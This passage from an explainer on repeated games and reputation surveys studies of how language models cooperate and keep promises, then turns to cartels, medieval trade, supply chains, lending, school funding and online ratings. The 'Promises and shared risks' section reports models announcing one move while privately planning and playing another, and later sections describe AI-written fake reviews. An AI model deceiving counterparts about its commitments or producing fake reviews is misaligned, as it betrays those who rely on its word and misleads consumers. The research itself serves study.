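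The models also did not respond to δ as the theory predicts. With simple records, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.41 and then 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. With a fixed partner, it was 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84. Human subjects, by contrast, cooperate more when another round is more likely. Since the researchers ran each combination only three times, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the payoffs show no sign of the expected increase.

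### Two models over ten rounds

An earlier study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play 144 kinds of two-player games. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this. The researchers then looked more closely at a prisoner's dilemma with g = 2/3 and ℓ = 5/3. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but if its partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

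This looks like grim trigger, but GPT-4 doesn't seem to have responded to the incentives that make grim trigger work. It didn't change its behavior in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection, much as people do.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, asking GPT-4 to predict the person's next move before choosing its own slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

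Other models behave very differently from GPT-4. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that required coordination or several steps of reasoning.

The models differ most clearly in the last of the ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last, when it had nothing left to gain from its partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in round nine, but never in round ten. Affonso compares this to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation and then exploits it. Gemini 3 Pro's play can be described more simply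 as a threshold strategy, which experienced human subjects also use. Its moves don't show that it was trying to influence beliefs about its type.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, but models from the same developer can differ greatly. OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5% and 53.7% of the time. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall across OpenAI's generations, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but this partly reflects model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Over a similar period, cooperation among Google's models rose from a low of 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to a high of 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Results for one version therefore don't reliably predict how the next will behave.

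### Promises and shared risks

Players who can talk may use promises to coordinate, and in a repeated game the others can stop believing a player who breaks them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, each with five players and ten rounds. In every round, the models wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose their actual move. After each round, they rated how much they trusted the others.

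How often a model broke its word varied by game, from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 10% to 99% for Llama-4-Maverick and from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6. Where the rates were highest, the model's private plan already included the lie in more than 90% of cases.

A broken announcement doesn't always hurt the other players, so the rate of broken announcements isn't a measure of exploitation. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, though all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. In groups of GPT-5.2, the models usually announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one, which left each with the equilibrium payoff of 2. Llama-4-Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and ordered a cheap one, and it averaged 2.99, almost the full payoff from cooperation.

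Repetition made some models more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, but only 6% of the time in the second and 12% to 28% after that. GPT-5.2 lied in at least 90% of cases throughout. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and persisted for all ten.

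In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a group facing a shared risk. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), so reaching the target is better for the group than contributing nothing only when p is above 1/2.

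The researchers tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. In groups of copies of one model, all except Grok 4.20 contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, although this lowered their own payoff and helped nobody. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%.

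One unreliable player can make a group miss its target when the others pay only what is needed. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually paid nothing in the last round. Paying was still the rational choice in that round. After nine rounds of paying 2, a player has 22 left. If the others pay again, paying 2 more secures 20, while paying nothing leaves an expected 22(1 − p), where p is the probability of losing the remaining money if the group misses the target. Paying is better whenever p is above 1/11, which was true in all of these games.

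### Wording, memory and instructions

These results could depend on how researchers describe a game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by multiplying every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars, this doesn't change the incentives. They ran 10,000 games in five languages with GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

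Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Some may have misread the game, because the prompt described payoffs as penalties to minimize, and the Chinese and Arabic versions also told players to maximize a reward. Either way, a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs and one wording may not hold when the same game is rescaled or reworded.

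The story around a game also affects how models play. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that when GPT-4 played a single prisoner's dilemma presented as a situation between friends, it argued that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. In theory, having no later round is a reason to defect. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 20 personalities and had them talk with GPT-4.1 mini during a 15-round game. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds, but two of the small models cooperated throughout most of their games while the other two varied more.

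Language models may also have been trained on texts about these games. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and gave the moves neutral labels, but in a response they print, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies the payoffs as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Its defection in single games could therefore be a textbook answer repeated from its training data. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the cooperation in repeated games, because the models did better in the less familiar simultaneous trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

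The instructions may also explain this result. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximize their own points, which in a single game means defecting. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would behave without that instruction.

Huynh and colleagues compared prompts that stated no goal with prompts telling the model that only its own final payoff mattered. When the risk was zero, this instruction reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed. At a risk of 10%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units each, although the group would do better to contribute nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the level of risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

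With the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues also asked the models in separate calls whether contributing or keeping everything would pay more on average. All except Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount regardless of the risk.

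## Evidence from markets and communities

An experimenter sets the payoffs and δ in a laboratory, but nobody can observe how much weight a trader in a real market puts on next month's income, or what she would do to a partner who cheated. Threats that work are especially hard to study because nobody carries them out. Two firms that charge high prices year after year might be deterring each other with grim trigger, or they might have high costs.

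Researchers therefore look for events that change the value of future dealings or the temptation to cheat, and check whether people's behavior changes as the theory predicts. The same pattern can also arise because courts enforce the deals, partners are kind to each other, or dishonest people have dropped out, leaving those who would be honest anyway.

### Price wars in which nobody cheats

From 1880 to 1886, a cartel of American railroads called the Joint Executive Committee controlled the transport of grain between Chicago and New York. It operated openly, since cartels were legal until the Sherman Act of 1890. Its agreements often broke down and the railroads kept renegotiating them, which suggests that members kept cheating and the cartel kept failing.

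Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) showed that a cartel can go through repeated price wars even if no member ever cheats. In their model, several firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. A firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output. Demand varies at random and no firm observes it directly, so a low price could result from a rival's overproduction or from weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. They restrict output until the price falls below it, then produce the stage-game equilibrium amount for a fixed number of rounds, and then restrict output again.

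Suppose each firm earns 1 a round while the cartel holds and 0 during a price war, and δ is 0.9. If every firm keeps to the agreement, weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in 10% of rounds. A firm that overproduces gains 0.5 and raises this chance to 40%. Let F be the chance of a low price, T − 1 the length of a price war, and V a firm's total discounted payoff from the start of a cooperative round. Then

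V = 1 / (1 − δ + F(δ − δᵀ)),

and a price war costs the firm (δ − δᵀ)V. Overproducing adds 0.3 to the chance of a war, so it doesn't pay if 0.3(δ − δᵀ)V is at least 0.5. With two-round wars, this expected loss is only 0.44. With three-round wars it is 0.59, which is enough.

V is then about 8.0, compared with 10 if price wars never happened and 5.3 if the first low price ended cooperation forever. On average, the firms cooperate for ten rounds and then have a price war for three, although none of them has broken the agreement.

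Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so a low price means only that demand was weak. The firms start a price war anyway because, if they ignored low prices, every firm would overproduce, since doing so would carry no risk. As with grim trigger, the threat is credible because a price war only repeats an equilibrium of the stage game.

In the full model, a firm can exceed its share by any amount, however small. The cartel then earns the most by giving up some of the monopoly profit in good times, because firms that are less tempted to cheat can be deterred with fewer or shorter price wars. Green and Porter drew a lesson for policy from the fact that price wars hold the cartel together in this model. People had often taken recurring price wars as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing, and therefore saw no need for governments to intervene.

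The model also makes collusion easier to detect, because a market that alternates between collusion and competition looks different from one that is always competitive. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data on the railroads to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the movements in prices and quantities, or whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition. He rejected the hypothesis that no switch took place.

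That result doesn't show what set off the price wars. They could have followed weak demand, as in Green and Porter's model, or actual cheating, or a quarrel over market shares. In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, firms instead lower prices in booms, when the temptation to undercut is greatest. Ellison (1994) adapted both theories to the cartel in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and estimated several models of how the price wars arose. He found "some support" for Green and Porter's predictions. He also investigated whether railroads had secretly cut their prices, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

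Other researchers explain the same six years differently. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) find that markups in stable periods followed predictable cycles in demand, and that mistaken expectations about New York grain prices triggered the unstable periods. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the approaching opening of the Great Lakes, which let ships compete for the grain again. These cuts also fit the logic of repeated games, because future cooperation is worth less when ships are about to take much of the traffic, and a lower rate reduces the temptation to cheat. But this drop in demand is predictable and visible to everyone, unlike the hidden shocks in Green and Porter's model.

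*The JEC Revisited* points instead to the railroads' heavy debts. A cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. The comparison involves only two cartels, so any other difference between them could also explain the railroads' breakdowns. Porter's evidence that conduct switched is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

### Boycotts or courts in medieval trade

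In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant often sent goods to an agent overseas, who sold them and could lie about the price. The traders' letters survive in the Geniza, a store of discarded documents in a Cairo synagogue.

In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) used these letters to argue that the merchants relied on a coalition whose members shared news and refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. An agent who works equally often for ten merchants loses a tenth of his future work if one drops him, but all of it if they all do.

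Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of the examples Greif cites shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally. Such a web could work through each merchant's own dealings with an agent, without a boycott by people the agent had never wronged.

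Greif replied to an early version of Edwards and Ogilvie's argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He used a quantitative analysis of the surviving sources to argue that the law played only a marginal role in controlling agents. He also objected that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with trade. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, an article on his work, the traders could go to Muslim or Jewish courts but considered both kinds of court slow and badly informed. The article also describes an embargo that made the ruler of Sicily withdraw an extra tariff after a year. The embargo shows that the traders could act together against a ruler, but not that they boycotted dishonest agents.

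The best evidence for Greif's account would be letters in which merchants turn down a profitable agent because he cheated somebody else. But if agents feared a boycott, few would have cheated, so such letters would be rare even if Greif is right. Counting lawsuits to measure how well a court deters cheating has the same weakness, because few cases arise when people fear the court.

The two sides still disagree. Greif argues in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that a shared reputation was especially important among the Maghribis, while the Genoese relied more on law and on reputations between individual partners. In his guide to the *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, he writes that this reply refutes Edwards and Ogilvie. He adds that he has long held that courts and reputation generally both matter, but that their relative importance depends on the historical context. Goldberg (2012) reconstructed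 the merchants' business from letters, accounts and court testimony, and describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The law could therefore explain at least some of the honesty that Greif attributes to the coalition.

### Which buyers get the roses

Courts matter much less in the trade between Kenyan rose farms and their foreign buyers, because suing across borders costs too much. A farm can supply a regular buyer at an agreed price, or break its promise and sell the roses at the Dutch auctions. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses this choice to estimate what the relationships are worth.

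The condition for honesty is d ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − e). Researchers can't observe δ or the future profit v − e, but they can measure the temptation, d, by comparing the auction price with the agreed price. If a farm keeps its promise, the right-hand side must be at least as large as d. For example, a farm that delivers 10,000 roses at the promised 20 cents each when the auction price is 35 cents gives up $1,500, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to the farm.

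A trading relationship is worth at least as much to a seller as the largest gain the seller has passed up to keep it. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* explains that flower farms still supply their regular buyers around Valentine's Day, when auction prices peak. Using the auction price to estimate the gain they pass up overstates it if a farm can't easily switch a shipment to the auction at short notice.

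Macchiavello and Morjaria found that the value of a relationship limited the volume of trade, and that older relationships were more valuable. Selection could explain part of the second finding, because relationships that were never worth much are less likely to last.

A better test came in early 2008, when violence after Kenya's election kept workers away from the farms. Farms that couldn't fill every order had to choose which buyers to prioritize. They delivered most reliably to buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliably to both new and long-standing ones.

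Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that farms want to convince buyers that they are reliable, as well as protect their most valuable relationships. If farms cared only about protecting those relationships, they would have favored their oldest buyers. If old partners were only insuring each other by tolerating shortfalls in a crisis, deliveries would have fallen steadily with the age of the relationship.

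For example, suppose a reliable farm delivers during a crisis with probability 0.8 and an unreliable one with probability 0.4. The table shows how sure a buyer is that the farm is reliable, before and after the crisis.

| Relationship | Before | After a delivery | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Medium | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Old | 95% | 97% | 86% |

A delivery makes by far the most difference to a buyer's trust when the buyer and seller have traded for a moderate length of time. A new buyer remains doubtful whether or not the seller delivers, while a long-standing buyer has seen enough to forgive a failure.

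Differences between farms could distort this pattern. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, found that larger exporters and those with direct contracts abroad lost fewer workers and less production. If such farms also tended to have relationships of a certain age, deliveries would vary with relationship age for reasons unrelated to reputation. Comparing buyers of the same farm avoids this problem, but some buyers may still have needed their roses more urgently than others.

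### Friends who guarantee a loan

Among neighbors, the relationship at stake may be a friendship. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2008) treats friendships as collateral that a borrower loses if she doesn't repay. It defines trust as the largest amount one person can borrow from another, which depends on the whole network of friendships. Suppose Ann's friendship with Bob is worth 2, hers with Carol is worth 3, and Carol's with Bob is worth 5. Ann can borrow 2 from Bob directly and another 3 because Carol can vouch for her, for a total of 5.

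In data from Peru, trust calculated from the network of friendships predicted who borrowed informally from whom. Dense networks are best for lending valuable things, because many overlapping friendships secure each loan, while loose networks are better for small favors such as passing on information. But friends also know and care more about each other, so the correlation between trust and borrowing doesn't show that people repay because they fear losing a friend.

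*Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that separates some of these explanations. A microfinance agency offered loans in two shantytowns in Lima to people who could find a cosigner. The researchers randomly varied the interest rate according to how closely the borrower and cosigner were connected. Borrowers valued having a friend rather than a stranger as cosigner about as much as a 3% change in monthly interest, according to J-PAL's *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru*. But when the difference in interest rates was large, borrowers switched to a cosigner who wasn't a friend.

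After the loans had gone through, a second lottery released some cosigners from their responsibility. By then everyone had chosen a cosigner, so selection can't explain any effect on repayment. Releasing the cosigner reduced repayment when the cosigner was a direct friend but made no difference otherwise. Karlan and colleagues conclude that people who weren't friends had cosigned only for borrowers they knew to be reliable. Friends had also accepted riskier borrowers, who repaid more often when a friend would otherwise have to pay.

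Such a borrower may repay because she fears losing the friendship or because she doesn't want to hurt someone she likes. The experiment rules out selection as the reason, but it can't distinguish between these two motives.

### Parents who don't pay for school

Villages face a similar problem when they raise money for a school, because a family benefits even if it doesn't contribute. *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2004) studied areas of rural western Kenya. More ethnically diverse areas had less funding for primary schools and worse facilities, and there was some evidence that they took worse care of their wells. The ethnic groups had settled there long ago and settlement patterns were stable, so the difference is unlikely to come from families moving towards better schools.

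Their explanation is that people find it harder to impose social sanctions across ethnic lines, which weakens the threat that supports contributions. School committees in diverse areas did impose fewer sanctions on parents who failed to pay, but this is a correlation. A committee might also give up on sanctions because too many parents are behind on payments, or because they disagree about what the school should provide.

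People might also contribute more in uniform villages because they are kinder to members of their own group. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, James Habyarimana and his co-authors tested this in games with 300 people from a slum in Kampala, Uganda. They found no evidence of greater altruism within ethnic groups, but players from the same group cooperated in settings where players from different groups didn't. Players from the same group also had closer social ties, which would make the threat of sanctions more effective.

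Ethnic diversity doesn't always weaken sanctions as it did in western Kenya. In *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg found no link between diversity and worse local public goods in postwar Sierra Leone. They used 1963 census data to account for the possibility that people had since moved.

### What a good record is worth online

Online marketplaces publish records of how sellers have treated strangers. Comparing sellers with good and bad records doesn't show what a record is worth, since the better-rated seller may also have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by working with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more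 when he used his usual name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

This premium could help keep sellers honest. Suppose a seller can gain the full price by taking a buyer's money and sending nothing, but would then lose the premium on all later sales. Losing the premium deters him if δ/(1 − δ) × 0.081 is at least 1, where δ is the weight he puts on his next sale. That requires a δ of at least about 0.925, which is plausible for a busy dealer but not for someone about to close his account. The calculation is optimistic, because Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings didn't hurt new sellers. Fraud laws and the platform's own penalties also discourage cheating, so the premium may not be what keeps sellers honest.

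A trader's record is informative only if the ratings in it are accurate. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other, so a seller could retaliate against a complaint by rating the buyer negatively. Buyers who expected this had a reason not to complain. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) reproduced the problem in laboratory markets. When they changed how participants received feedback, the ratings became more accurate, and trust and trade improved.

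In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers, which removed the threat of retaliation. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that marketplace quality then improved. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to selection, meaning that low-quality sellers left or lost market share, and the rest to sellers improving their service.

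Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, studied the same change and reached a different conclusion. Buyers became more satisfied, but sellers didn't leave at a higher rate, so the improvement came from sellers behaving better. They used detailed ratings that eBay showed only as averages. Sellers couldn't tell which buyer had given a low score, so buyers had less reason to fear retaliation even before 2008.

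The studies partly measure different things. Hui and colleagues also count it as selection when a poor seller stays on the site but sells less, while Klein and colleagues focus on whether sellers exit and whether those who stay improve. But this doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because Hui and colleagues say that exits were the main reason poor sellers lost market share. Both teams conclude that more honest ratings improved the market. It is still uncertain how much of the improvement came from the incentive to protect a reputation.

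### Inflated and fake ratings

Leaving a bad rating can be unpleasant or harmful for the rater even if the seller doesn't retaliate. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Their earlier *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017) attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards among raters rather than to better sellers. Raters were candid when that site introduced private feedback, but scores began to rise once it made this feedback public.

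Rating inflation can reinforce itself. If nearly everyone gets five stars, a four-star rating looks like a serious complaint and may do the seller more harm, so buyers become more reluctant to give one. Top ratings also become less informative. If good sellers get five stars in 95% of sales and bad ones in 85%, each five-star rating raises the odds that a seller is good by only 12%. A lower rating cuts those odds by two-thirds, so buyers can still learn from the few low ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) are more optimistic in *Learning from Online Ratings*. In their model, fitted to eBay data, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with a probability above 95%.

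High ratings don't always mean high quality, even when buyers rate honestly. *Harvesting Ratings* presents a model in which buyers rate value for money. A new seller of low-quality goods may start with low prices to collect good ratings, which later customers mistake for a sign of high quality.

Sellers can also buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* tracked Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. The products' average ratings rose significantly, but only for a short time. Using a temporary change in Amazon's policy, the researchers showed that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 1,500 such products, whose unit sales rose by an average of 27.2% even though the sellers raised their prices. Honest competitors lost sales. Buyers evidently respond to records, which gives dishonest sellers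 a reason to forge them.

Language models have made fake reviews easier to produce. McGraw Hill's *Fake Online Reviews Become More Common with AI* (2025) reports on a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. The study classed more than 10 million as fake and more than 2 million as partly or entirely written by AI. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against fake reviews in 2024, including those written by AI.

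ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes research by Balázs Kovács, which found that people can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones. Readers may still find AI-written reviews less useful. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, found that reviews on Yelp and Amazon seemed worse to readers when a detector found signs of AI use. The result was similar when they followed the same reviewers over time, so it doesn't just reflect weaker writers turning to AI. The study doesn't measure fraud, since a reviewer who uses AI may be honest.

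Many shoppers now read an AI-written summary instead of the reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* finds that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Relative to the average rating, the summaries are also more positive for products with many fake reviews than for other products. Some evidence suggests that this improves the sales ranks of sellers who manipulate their reviews.
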